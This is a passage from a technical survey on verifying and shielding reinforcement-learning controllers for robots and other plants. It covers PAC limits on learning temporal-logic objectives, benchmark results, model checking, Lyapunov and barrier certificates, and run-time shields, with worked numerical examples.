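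If the learner has seen either outcome, it knows the answer. If it has seen neither, it can only guess. The probability of seeing nothing in N presses is (1 − p)^N, and half of the guesses will be wrong, so to keep the risk of a wrong choice below δ the learner needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 10%, this is 161 presses if p is 1 in 100, 1,609 if p is 1 in 1,000, and 1.6 million if p is 1 in a million. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every plant. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on the process with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal controller rose steeply as p fell.

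In the same year, Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications. In a simplified form of their example, a robot can stay in one room for ever or move to another. One room is safe, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation at each step. After 1,000 steps of training, the learner has almost certainly seen no violation in either room. Yet if the robot stays in the unsafe room for ever, the probability that it is "always safe" is zero. Discounted rewards are much less sensitive to such small differences in violation probability, which is why PAC algorithms exist for them.

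These results matter little for a robot with a short working life, because even in the worse room the chance of a violation within 10,000 steps is only 1%. The theorems also concern the worst possible plant, so a learner may well find an excellent controller for a particular robot, but its samples alone can't establish that it has done so. Exact synthesis avoids this problem because it receives the transition probabilities as input.

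### Four replies

The simplest reply is to give the robot a deadline, such as "complete 20 rounds within 1,000 steps without entering C". Whether a run satisfies this formula is known within 1,000 steps, so the positive half of Yang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a PAC algorithm exists. A finite service life is a reasonable assumption for most machines. Plain LTL is clumsy for such requirements, since "A holds for 100 steps" takes 100 terms, but researchers have developed more compact languages.

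Another response is to change the meaning of the temporal operators so that distant events are discounted. Yang and colleagues conjectured that several such objectives are learnable. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves learnability for a broad class of objectives whose value can be determined to any desired accuracy from a finite initial part of the run. But the learner optimises the discounted formula, and the two-route example shows that the best controller for a discounted objective can violate the original one with certainty.

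A third option is to assume something about the transition probabilities. If the designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 1%, 161 presses are enough in the room with the buttons. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm that relies on such a lower bound, and another that must be given the time the plant takes to settle into a steady pattern. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) presents another. By the negative theorem, the number of samples it needs must also depend on some property of the plant beyond its size. A designer can often look up the smallest probability in a simulator, but nobody knows the probabilities of rare events on real hardware.

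Finally, a learning algorithm can be guaranteed to approach the best controller eventually, with no bound on how long that takes. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives an algorithm for "eventually reach the target" that converges in this way, and explains that any such algorithm can be extended to all LTL formulas. A 2024 method had already achieved convergence for LTL by solving a series of discounted problems with γ moving towards 1. Knowing that an algorithm converges is useful when choosing one, but convergence guarantees nothing about the controller that exists when training stops.

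### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent work aims to train one controller that can follow formulas it has never seen. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) breaks the automaton into subgoals, which for the patrol robot are "reach A, avoid C" and then "reach B, avoid C". Its method, GenZ-LTL, trains a network on randomly chosen subgoals, then gives it a new formula's subgoals one at a time. GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a hard constraint in training, whereas earlier methods mostly trade it off against progress. It learns a separate estimate of the worst violation ahead.

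In one test, a simulated robot with a distance sensor moved among randomly placed coloured regions. On four complex tasks that can be completed in a finite number of steps, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of runs. Among older methods, DeepLTL reached 87%, GCRL-LTL and RAD-embeddings both reached 70%, and LTL2Action reached 12%.

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same group, compares these methods in 19 variants of several environments. One of its tasks, to visit blue and green for ever and never enter yellow or magenta, is almost the same as the patrol example. No finite run can satisfy this formula, so Guo, İşik and colleagues couldn't measure a success rate. Instead, they counted violations, and completed rounds in runs without a violation.

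| Method | Mobile robot: runs with a violation | Rounds | Robot arm: runs with a violation | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 46% | 30.3 | 25% | 9.6 |
| DeepLTL | 34% | 44.6 | 6% | 8.4 |
| GenZ-LTL | 4% | 54.9 | 0% | 12.0 |

GenZ-LTL made fewer mistakes and also completed more rounds, so the hard constraint didn't reduce its progress here. It did worse when several robots, each using a controller trained for one robot, had to work together. They completed only 69% of the tasks that required them to meet in the same region.

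Part of GenZ-LTL's success comes from a hand-designed simplification of the sensor data. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) notes that this simplification doesn't work in its warehouse environment, and proposes StructLTL, which doesn't use it. On two finite tasks where both methods apply, StructLTL succeeded in 93% and 99% of runs, compared with 92% and 97% for GenZ-LTL.

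Pursuing one subgoal at a time can also lead a robot into a dead end. If every subgoal times out, GenZ-LTL reports failure, even though trying the subgoals in another order might have worked.

### What a success rate leaves open

Each figure in these comparisons comes from five separately trained controllers with 100 test runs each. If one controller has no violations in 100 runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). The rates are also averages over random layouts, so they can hide a rare layout where the controller always fails.

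The length of the test also matters for tasks that never end. Guo and colleagues (2025) tested such tasks for a finite time, ten times the length of a training run. If 4% of test runs this long contain a violation and the risk stays constant, half of the robots will have entered a forbidden region after 17 runs.

One remedy is to separate training from evaluation. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains several agents on formulas over finite runs, fixes their controllers, and then uses fresh runs to estimate the probability that each formula holds. The result is an interval that contains the true probability with a stated confidence. Reusing the training runs would make the estimate too favourable, because the algorithm selected the controllers for doing well on those runs.

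### Computing the probability for a trained controller

When a model of the plant is available, a model checker can compute the probability instead of estimating it, as it did for the ACAS X table. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) apply this to neural controllers that choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Their program starts in the initial state, computes the network's action probabilities, adds every possible next state, and repeats this until it finds no new states.

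In one example, "up" leads from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.2 and to state 3 with probability 0.8. "Down" leads to state 3 with probability 0.4 and to state 4 with probability 0.6. The network chooses "up" 30% of the time and "down" 70%. The probability of moving to state 3 is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the probabilities for states 2 and 4 are 0.06 and 0.42. Replacing every choice with probabilities gives an ordinary Markov chain, and the model checker Storm then computes, for example, the probability of ever reaching a collision.

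The program runs the network without analysing its internals, so the number of layers and neurons doesn't limit the method. The method does require finitely many states and actions, and a controller without memory. A controller trained with an automaton can meet the memory requirement if the model includes the automaton's state.

The results depend on whether the controller picks its actions at random. In a model of the video game Crazy Climber, a controller that always took its most probable action had a collision probability of 0, but the probability was 1 when the same network drew its actions at random, as in training. Over an unlimited run, even a tiny chance of a bad action at some recurring point is enough to raise the probability to 1. Guo and colleagues tested their controllers without random choice, so their figures don't apply to the same controllers when they draw actions at random.

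The check for Crazy Climber took 22 minutes, probably because the program had to run the network in each of 40,960 states. Storm analysed the complete model, with every action allowed and no network, in 0.4 seconds. In all four of Gross and Spieker's tests, the random controller could reach every state in the complete model, so building only the states it reached did not make the model smaller. For plants this small, computing a controller from the model would probably be much faster than checking the trained one. The check is more useful when the full model is too large to build and the controller reaches only a small part of it.

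*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles continuous states by grouping similar states into regions and computing lower and upper limits on each action's probability within a region. Assuming the worst case inside these limits gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. Unlike Gross and Spieker's method, this one has to analyse the network itself, so the network's size again affects how hard the analysis is.

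Both guarantees hold only for the model. Gross and Spieker compute an exact probability from given transition probabilities, and Bacci and Parker assume a known rule for how each action changes the state.

### Checking inside the search (SMC-ES)

Many plants have a simulator but no model small enough for Storm. For these, statistical model checking replaces the exhaustive calculation with random simulations and a bound on the error. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds statistical model checking into the search for a controller. Its specification, which isn't a temporal logic formula, requires that the robot never enter an unsafe state, such as having fallen over, during a run of fixed length, and that it earn at least a stated total reward.

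The algorithm starts with a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and searches for a network that meets the specification in all of them. It changes the network's parameters by a small random amount in one direction and then in the opposite one, simulates both versions, and after many such pairs moves the parameters towards the better results. It then tests the network on new random scenarios. If any fail, it adds those to the set and resumes the search. If none fail, it returns the network with a certificate that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of scenarios violate the specification.

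A single test at this level needs 459 runs without a failure, because 0.99^459 is just under 1%. Curcio and colleagues used well over 1,000. The extra runs help because the loop may test many candidates, and each test is another chance for a bad network to pass by luck. A network that fails in 1% of scenarios has only about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 runs.

They also tested 25 published controllers for four simulated robots, checking only whether the robot reached an unsafe state. Nineteen failed, including all four for a humanoid. Standard algorithms had trained these controllers with a reward for staying upright, so the designers had expressed the safety requirement but hadn't enforced it.

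For the humanoid, SMC-ES certified a reward of at least 12,240, above the best average among the methods it was compared with (11,888). For a four-legged robot, it certified 6,505, but the best published average was 10,133. When the robots also had to obey a speed limit, the certified controllers never exceeded it in their final tests. The search for the humanoid controller took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or about 10,900 hours on a single core. Ordinary training takes 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor.

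The certificate allows the humanoid to fall in up to one scenario in a hundred and covers only runs of limited length, so it is weaker than Curcio and colleagues' claim that the humanoid never falls, whatever its starting state. The number of test runs needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the bound on the failure probability. A bound of one failure in a billion runs would take about 4.6 billion simulations without a failure.

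The certificate also depends on the simulator and on how it draws the scenarios. SMC-ES found certified controllers even with 1% random noise on sensors and motors, though rewards were somewhat lower for most robots. But this noise was also simulated, and Curcio and colleagues have not yet tested the controllers on physical robots.

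## Stabilising controllers trained with a proof, and proofs for controllers already trained

Model checkers such as Storm need a finite set of states, and statistical certificates always allow some failures. For a machine that moves continuously, engineers can instead look for a certificate that is a function proving the closed loop safe or stable. Researchers often test such methods on the same few balancing tasks. An inverted pendulum is a rod that a motor must hold upright, and its state is its angle and speed of rotation. In cart-pole, which has four state variables, a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. A planar quadrotor is a drone that flies in a vertical plane. Its six state variables are two position coordinates, a tilt angle, and the rate at which each of these changes.

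One approach trains the controller and its certificate together, so that training favours controllers that are easy to prove safe. Another leaves an already trained controller unchanged and searches only for a proof.

### A Lyapunov function checked by hand

A Lyapunov function V is a kind of energy that runs out as the system settles. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the conditions for a controller that acts in discrete steps, where g(x) is the state that follows x:

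- V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else in a region S.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, with some fixed κ > 0.
- The closed loop never leaves S.

If all three hold, every run that starts in S converges to the target. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the system converges to the target, so S is proven to lie within it.

Take a system with one state variable, whose next state is 2x + u. Left alone, its error doubles at every step, much as a pendulum falls faster the further it leans. The motor is limited to −1 ≤ u ≤ 1. The controller applies u = −1.5x, or full force when that exceeds the limit. We try V = x² on the region |x| ≤ 0.9:

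- If |x| ≤ 2/3, the next state is 0.5x, so V drops to a quarter of its value.
- If x is between 2/3 and 0.9, the motor is at full force and the next state is 2x − 1. This is at most 0.89 times x, so V drops by at least 20%. The same holds on the negative side.

V therefore always falls by at least 20%, so |x| can't grow beyond 0.9, which completes the proof with κ = 0.2. At x = 1, full force can only hold the system in place, and beyond that no controller can bring it back.

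For a pendulum, the region where V(x) < ρ has a curved edge, but verifiers work on boxes. Li and colleagues therefore draw a box around the region and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to check every state in the box. Each state must either lie outside the region, with V(x) ≥ ρ, or satisfy the decrease condition and have its next state in the box.

### Barrier and reach-avoid certificates

A barrier certificate proves that a system stays safe, whether or not it settles. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use a function B with these properties:

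- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, B decreases as the system moves.

To become unsafe, a run would have to cross the border where B = 0, and it can't, because B is decreasing there.

The car from the first section, which brakes fully once the gap p is 12 m, has such a certificate for closing speeds v of up to 10 m/s. Let B = v²/9 − p. In a collision p ≤ 0, so B is positive if the car is still closing in. At the start p is at least 20 m, so B is negative. Where B = 0, the gap is v²/9, which is at most 11.1 m, so the car is already braking. Braking at 5 m/s² makes v²/9 fall at a rate of 10v/9 while the gap shrinks at rate v, so B falls at a rate of v/9 and cannot become positive. If the car can start at 12 m/s, B reaches 0 at a gap of 16 m, where the car is still holding its speed. B is increasing there, so the proof fails. The car is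 in fact unsafe at that speed, because it needs 14.4 m to stop and only starts braking at 12 m.

When random disturbances act on the plant, the specification is usually a probability: reach the target without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, work with reach-avoid certificates, which are functions C that are never negative and meet these conditions:

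- C(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- C(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever C(x) < 1/(1 − ρ), the average value of C after the next step is lower than C(x) by at least some fixed amount.

For ρ = 0.99, C starts at 1 or less and must rise to at least 100 before a run can become unsafe. C falls on average and can't go below zero, so it reaches 100 in at most 1% of runs. A run also can't continue forever without becoming unsafe or reaching the target, because the average value of C would eventually have to become negative. At least 99% of runs therefore reach the target.

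### Training on counterexamples

Nobody knows a suitable V for most neural controllers, so researchers represent it as a second neural network and train both. The usual method is a counterexample-guided loop:

1. Train the controller and the certificate on a sample of states.
2. Search for a state where one of the certificate's conditions fails. A verifier can do this, or a faster gradient search that moves sampled states towards the worst violation.
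3. Add the states found to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds nothing more, ask a verifier for a proof.

In the one-dimensional example, the loop might begin with the controller u = −0.8x. The next state is then 1.2x, and the search finds the state x = 0.5, where V rises from 0.25 to 0.36. Training on this state strengthens the controller's response until V falls there.

Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the loop typically needs a specially designed starting point, and that the networks it produces may still be hard to verify. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, also point out that it isn't obvious which states to sample, or how many.

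### Training on the verifier's own bound

Two safe controllers can differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. In the one-dimensional system, u = −1.2x and u = −1.5x are both safe on the box from x = 0.5 to 0.6. Suppose a simple verifier bounds 2x and u separately and then adds the bounds. With u = −1.2x, 2x is at most 1.2 and u is at most −0.6, so the verifier's upper bound on the next state is 0.6. By that bound, V could be 0.36 after the step, and it may have been only 0.25 before. The check is therefore inconclusive, even though the next state is always 0.8x and V always falls. The verifier has to split the box into three pieces to prove this controller safe. With u = −1.5x, u is at most −0.75, so V is at most 0.2025 after the step, and the verifier proves the whole box at once.

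Certified training exploits this difference by using the verifier's bound as the training objective. The bounds that α,β-CROWN computes are differentiable, so a training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each network weight would change them. The algorithm divides the state space into boxes and computes a worst-case bound for the certificate condition in each. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the shortfall, and splits any box where this fails. Li and colleagues (2026) report that, on the planar quadrotor, certified training produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

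Faster verification doesn't mean that training succeeds more often. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with a certified-training method from 2024. The older method succeeded in four of five attempts on a pendulum with a strong motor, two of five with a weak motor, and one of five on cart-pole. The two-stage method succeeded in every attempt.

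Its first stage produces a controller that nearly works and an estimate of its region of attraction. The estimate relies on Zubov's theorem, which describes a function that is below 1 inside the true region of attraction and approaches 1 at its edge. Training draws samples from both sides of the estimated region's current edge. For cart-pole, the region found fills less than 1% of the training box, so random samples would nearly all fall outside it. Training also expands the box to include the states that converging runs pass through. The second stage uses counterexamples to remove the remaining violations.

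| System | State variables | Successful attempts | Basis for counting a success | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 5 of 5 | Proof | 3.6 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 5 of 5 | Proof | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 5 of 5 | Gradient search found no violation | 58 hours, for a weaker property |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 5 of 5 | Sampled runs all converged | No proof |

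The success rate is the same in every row, but only the first two rest on proofs of stability. For the planar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN proved that the drone never leaves a certain set once inside, which doesn't show that it gets there from the rest of the claimed region. These systems run in continuous time, so the verifier has to bound the derivative of V. The derivative contains many products, which linear bounds approximate poorly, especially with more state variables. Even so, the verifier was far faster than dReal, a general-purpose solver that took 25 minutes for the same pendulum and returned no answer for cart-pole.

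Li and colleagues also tried each stage alone on cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. Training only on counterexamples never produced a working controller. With only the first stage, all sampled runs converged in every attempt, but the gradient search found violations every time. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, more than a million sampled runs converged after both stages, but longer searches could often still find states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

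### Training for a fast, approximate check

Chaudhury and colleagues do not use a separate certificate. At every training step, their program computes boxes that enclose every state the system could be in after one time step, two and so on. The training objective rewards boxes that approach the goal, avoid the obstacles and stay small. The program uses a fast verifier with relatively loose bounds so that the same check could later run during operation.

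In one experiment, a simulated vehicle steered past two obstacles to a goal. A linear controller avoided the obstacles in all sampled runs, but its boxes overlapped one of them, so the check could not prove that it was safe. A neural controller reached the goal in 24 steps with every box clear of the obstacles.

In another, Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers that differed in how heavily the objective penalised large boxes. The vehicle's sampled runs were almost identical under both, but the boxes were much tighter for the controller with the heavier penalty. The difference therefore came from how well the verifier could bound each network.

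The method can also give a guarantee without a time limit. For one controller, the box at step 23 lay entirely inside the box at step 22, so a vehicle that enters the step-22 box can never leave it. Chaudhury and colleagues also trained a controller for a quadrotor with six state variables (position and velocity in three dimensions), and none of its boxes touched an obstacle over 20 steps. These are single demonstrations without success rates. The training objective only discourages violations, so a controller trained this way still needs a final check.

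### Searching only for the proof

Kranzlmüller and colleagues leave the system unchanged and train only a barrier certificate, B. They pass whole sets of states through the certificate network, rather than sample points, and compute bounds on its output. The loss measures how far these bounds are from satisfying the three barrier conditions. For the condition on the border, where B is zero, the program repeatedly splits the state space, discards pieces where B can't be zero, and bounds the change in B on the rest. Training that reaches zero loss therefore proves that the conditions hold in every state.

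The method found a certificate in all ten attempts on each of 13 benchmark systems with two to nine state variables. Average times ranged from half a second to 19 seconds. The established tool FOSSIL, which alternates between training and verification, succeeded in eight of ten attempts on a system with eight variables. It took 48 seconds on that system, compared with one second for the new method. But FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19. The benchmarks are fairly simple equations, so these results don't show how well the method would handle a large neural controller inside the loop.

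Badings and colleagues start from a neural controller trained with any reinforcement learning algorithm. They describe their problem as verifying this controller, but their program also adjusts it while training the certificate, so, as they acknowledge, it solves a synthesis problem. The proof applies to the final version of the controller.

Badings and colleagues' main contribution is a way to prove guarantees with very high probabilities. For ρ = 99.9999%, a reach-avoid certificate must rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least a million in the unsafe ones, so it must be very steep somewhere. The verifier evaluates the certificate at grid points and uses a bound on its steepness, called a Lipschitz constant, to cover the states in between, so a steep certificate needs an extremely fine grid. Badings and colleagues instead train the logarithm of the certificate, which only has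 to rise from 0 to 13.8. In one of their calculations for ρ = 99.99%, this allowed a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, or at least 3,600 times fewer points for a system with two variables. They also found a way to compute tighter Lipschitz constants for neural networks.

With both improvements, the program proved a probability of 99.9999% for a pendulum with random disturbances in an average of 137 seconds. The version without them took 721 seconds to prove 80% and couldn't reliably prove 90% within half an hour. The new method also reached 99.9999% on the other three tasks with two state variables. On a robot with three variables, it reached 99.99% but not 99.9999%. On a task with four, it proved 99.99% in five of ten attempts, each within 90 minutes.

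The choice of starting controller made some difference. Badings and colleagues had trained the original controllers to avoid abrupt responses, which lowers the Lipschitz constant. They then tried ordinary controllers from four other algorithms, each trained for three different lengths of time. For the pendulum, the program reliably handled all twelve combinations with one choice of settings, with average times of 334 to 708 seconds, but failed on five with another. Proofs tended to take slightly longer for controllers with more training, which they suggest may be a sign of too much optimisation for reward.

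### Why a proof attempt fails

As with reachable sets, a failed check can mean that the controller is unsafe or that the verifier's bounds are too loose. With certificates, it can also mean that no certificate of the chosen form exists, however precise the bounds. Each case needs a different remedy. Calling a state where V rises a "counterexample" can obscure the difference, because such a state disproves the certificate but not the controller.

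A modified version of the one-dimensional controller shows this. It applies u = −3.5x when x is positive and u = −2.5x when x is negative. Near zero, where the force limit doesn't matter, a positive state x is followed by −1.5x and a negative one by −0.5x. Starting from 0.2, the system moves to −0.3, then 0.15, then −0.225, and it converges to zero because every two steps reduce its distance from zero by a quarter. But V = x² rises from 0.04 to 0.09 on the first step.

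No continuous, symmetric V can work here. It would have to be lower at 0.3 than at 0.2, lower at 0.2 than at 0.133, and so on, so it would increase as x approached zero, but a Lyapunov function must be zero there. An asymmetric function does work: if V is 3x² for positive x and x² for negative x, it falls by exactly a quarter at every step. An engineer who tried only symmetric functions might have retrained a good controller unnecessarily.

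Experiments by Kranzlmüller and colleagues separate the second and third explanations for one benchmark, a system with an exponential term. A linear certificate failed in all ten attempts under each of four precision settings, which suggests that no linear function works. A deeper network also failed in every attempt when the program enclosed the border after only one round of splitting, but it succeeded in nine of ten attempts after a second round. The network and the system were the same, so loose bounds had caused the earlier failures. A more flexible certificate can also do worse. For a linear system with four variables, the linear certificate always succeeded, while the deeper network succeeded in only three to five of ten attempts.

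Badings and colleagues build a similar test into their program. At each grid point, the verifier checks a stricter condition than the certificate's own, because the check has to cover the surrounding states too. If only the stricter condition fails, the program refines the grid around that point. If the certificate's own condition fails at the point, a finer grid would not help, so the program goes back to training.

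Neither test shows that a controller is unsafe, because that requires a concrete bad run. A natural first step is to simulate the system from starting states near the suspected problem. If the simulations converge, a smaller claim may still be provable. When the version of α,β-CROWN by Li and colleagues (2025) finds a violation near the edge of the claimed region, it shrinks the region to exclude the violation and continues, keeping the parts of the proof already completed.

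### The case against training first

Jin, Tian and colleagues argue against the train-then-verify approach in *Trainify*. They say trained systems are difficult to verify because the state space is continuous, the plant is non-linear and the network is opaque. Over-approximation can leave the result inconclusive. Errors are also found only after resource-intensive training, and retraining to fix one property may unpredictably affect others.

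Trainify instead verifies the controller throughout training. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the box rather than the exact state, so the controller takes the same action everywhere in a box. An ordinary model checker can then examine the resulting finite system, including for properties such as "eventually reach the goal". If a property fails, Trainify splits the boxes in the counterexample and resumes training.

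Two of the difficulties Jin and colleagues list, continuous state spaces and non-linear motion, don't depend on when verification takes place. The planar quadrotor has both, and α,β-CROWN couldn't prove it stable even after joint training. Trainify avoids the continuous state space by restricting the controller to one action per box. Engineers can impose a similar restriction after training, as Bak and Tran did by rounding the inputs of the finished ACAS Xu networks.

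There is also no general barrier to proving a trained controller stable. If its runs converge quickly enough, we can define V(x) as the sum of the squared distances from the target over the future run from x. Each step removes the first term from this sum, so V falls. For the lopsided controller, this gives about 7.4x² on the right and 2.9x² on the left, which is a valid Lyapunov function. Li and colleagues (2025) use a continuous version of this sum to train theirs. For a complicated controller, however, V may be too intricate for a small network to represent or for a verifier to bound.

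Joint training made verification easier in these experiments, as the fivefold speed-up on the planar quadrotor and the pair of vehicle controllers show. But none of them measures how often training the controller before seeking a proof would fail. When Li and colleagues (2025) found that controllers from the first stage couldn't pass verification, the certificates also came from that stage, and the second stage changed both the controller and certificate networks. Badings and colleagues changed the controller as well. A fair test would keep an ordinary trained controller unchanged, use the same computing time to search for a certificate for it, and compare the success rates. The evidence so far supports the claim that training first makes a proof harder to find, but not that it makes one impossible to find.

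The argument about late errors is stronger. If a controller is unsafe, further work on the certificate will not help, and a check during training would have revealed the problem sooner. How much computation checking early saves depends on how much training needs compared with the repeated checks.

### What joint training costs

Joint training could make a controller worse at its task, since the easiest controller to verify isn't necessarily the best. In the one-dimensional example, u = −1.5x is easier to verify than u = −1.2x but uses 25% more force in the same state. Few studies measure this loss. Jin and colleagues report that on six classic control tasks, their controllers matched or exceeded conventionally trained ones in reward and robustness. Li and colleagues (2025) measure performance by the size of the region of attraction. Their region was about six times larger than the best earlier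 result for the pendulum with a strong motor, and 330 times larger for cart-pole. Those earlier results also came from methods that train a certificate, however, and the comparisons leave out energy use and how quickly the system settles.

The clearest loss in reward is about a third, for SMC-ES on the four-legged robot. However, this compares a certified minimum with a published average, and the minimum is naturally lower.

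The extra computing time is easier to see. Badings and colleagues trained each original controller in under 30 seconds, so the 137 seconds for the pendulum's certificate made the whole process more than five times as long. For cart-pole, the final proof alone took 21 hours. Chaudhury and colleagues computed a sequence of 24 boxes in each of 20,000 rounds of training for their vehicle. Better algorithms reduce this time considerably. On a standard two-variable test system, Chaudhury and colleagues' training took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for an earlier method that also verified during training but estimated the gradients numerically.

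Training a controller for fast verification is easier to justify if engineers will verify it many times. For example, a robot that encounters new obstacles may need its controller verified again during operation, and this training makes each check faster.

### What survives a change in the plant

A certificate proves something about one model of the plant. If the plant changes, for example because part of the floor under a robot becomes slippery, the proof no longer applies as it stands, but part of its guarantee may still hold. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) calculates how much still holds for reach-avoid certificates. The calculation requires knowing where the plant has changed, but not how it has changed.

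The calculation treats entering the changed area as a failure. Let m be the lowest value of the certificate C in that area. A run starts at 1 or below and has to climb to at least m to get in, so by the same argument as before, the probability of entering is at most 1/m. The new guarantee is therefore

ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m)

If m is below 1, the old certificate guarantees nothing. Lutz and colleagues prove that it can give no better guarantee without further information about the change, since in the worst case the system gets stuck in the changed area for ever.

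In the paper's example, a robot moves between two rooms of a warehouse without touching the walls, with a certified probability of at least 88%. Something then changes in another room. The robot doesn't need to enter that room, but random disturbances might push it in. The guarantee drops to 70%, which corresponds to a lowest certificate value of about 3.3 in that room. Neither the controller nor the certificate needs retraining.

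Lutz and colleagues tested nine such tasks with changes in seven rooms. Training a new certificate from scratch took about 15 minutes on average, and VeRecycle reduced the computation by three orders of magnitude. The quality of its result depends on the old certificate. Some certificates have low values only in the start and target rooms, and for these VeRecycle kept an average guarantee of 65%, compared with 64% after retraining the old certificate and 53% after training a new one. Others have low values in rooms the robot would hardly ever enter. This doesn't affect the original proof, but it lowers m if one of those rooms changes.

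The method is most useful when a long task consists of several separately certified parts. The guarantee for the warehouse robot's original route fell to zero when a room along it changed. VeRecycle recalculated the guarantee for each connection between rooms, and a standard shortest-path algorithm found another route with a guarantee of at least 33%. The alternatives were worse when the change was next to the final room. In those cases, VeRecycle kept an average guarantee of 24%, while retraining the old certificates recovered 40%.

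The formula gives no useful guarantee when a change affects the whole plant. If rain makes the entire road slippery, for example, the changed area includes the starting states, where C is at most 1. Engineers can prepare for some of these changes by building a margin into the original proof. In the one-dimensional example, V falls by at least 20% per step and the region ends at V = 0.81, so a disturbance that adds at most 0.16 to V at each step can't push the system out of the region. Li and colleagues (2026) give a general form of this condition that α,β-CROWN can check, but engineers have to choose the size of the disturbance before they know what will change.

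## Run-time shields placed over a trained controller

Like the filter in the car example, a shield keeps the closed loop safe even if the trained controller is bad. Engineers therefore don't need to prove anything about that controller or search for a certificate, which can take days or require changes to the controller. They generate the shield from the specification, and the trained controller still makes every decision the specification leaves open, such as how to save energy or drive comfortably.

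### Computing a shield from a safety game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The controller should switch the valve so that the heater uses little energy. Nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level, so the controller must learn this by trial and error. The safety specification is known in advance. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

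The construction has four steps:

1. Write a finite model of the plant, called an abstraction, that allows for everything the real plant might do that matters for safety. For the tank, it covers the water level and the possible flows but not the heater.
2. Translate the specification into an automaton, which here remembers how recently the valve switched, and combine it with the abstraction. The result has 602 states.
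3. Solve the safety game on these states, as for the robot controllers, to find the losing set.
4. In every other state, allow each action that is certain to keep the system outside the losing set.

The finished shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and can let in 6 litres in that time, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank. The shield also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed while up to 3 litres flow out.

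Synthesis for the corridor robot picked one move for each state. A shield instead allows every safe action and lets the trained controller choose among them. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, given the abstraction. It blocks an action only if, in some plant consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation whatever the controller did next. A coarser abstraction is consistent with more plants, so the shield blocks more actions.

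The abstraction can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, which keeps the safety game small. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine collects divers, the network receives images of the screen, but the shield needs only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board. The shields for the tank, a simulated car and two grid robots each took two seconds or less to compute.

### Shielding during training or only afterwards

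A shield that replaces unsafe actions works on a finished controller, and the controller needs no information about the shield. If the shield is active during training, it also prevents violations then, which matters when training takes place on real hardware. A shield used during training can also give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, instead of replacing unsafe ones.

When the shield replaces an unsafe action that the learner proposed, the training program can give the proposed action either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. A penalty teaches the learner to avoid such proposals but doesn't guarantee that it will, while the replacement's reward gives it no reason to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay active after training in both cases.

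In their experiments, the shielded learners never violated the specification. They usually learned faster than unshielded ones, though in Seaquest the two did equally well. The scoring rule made a difference on a grid with a moving opponent, where only the version that ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for unsafe ones found the best path.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) warns that a controller trained with a shield may come to depend on it. Shielded training can also take longer. One combination of changes in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) made it five times slower, although a filter based on a barrier function could be much faster than the one used there.

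### The older Simplex design

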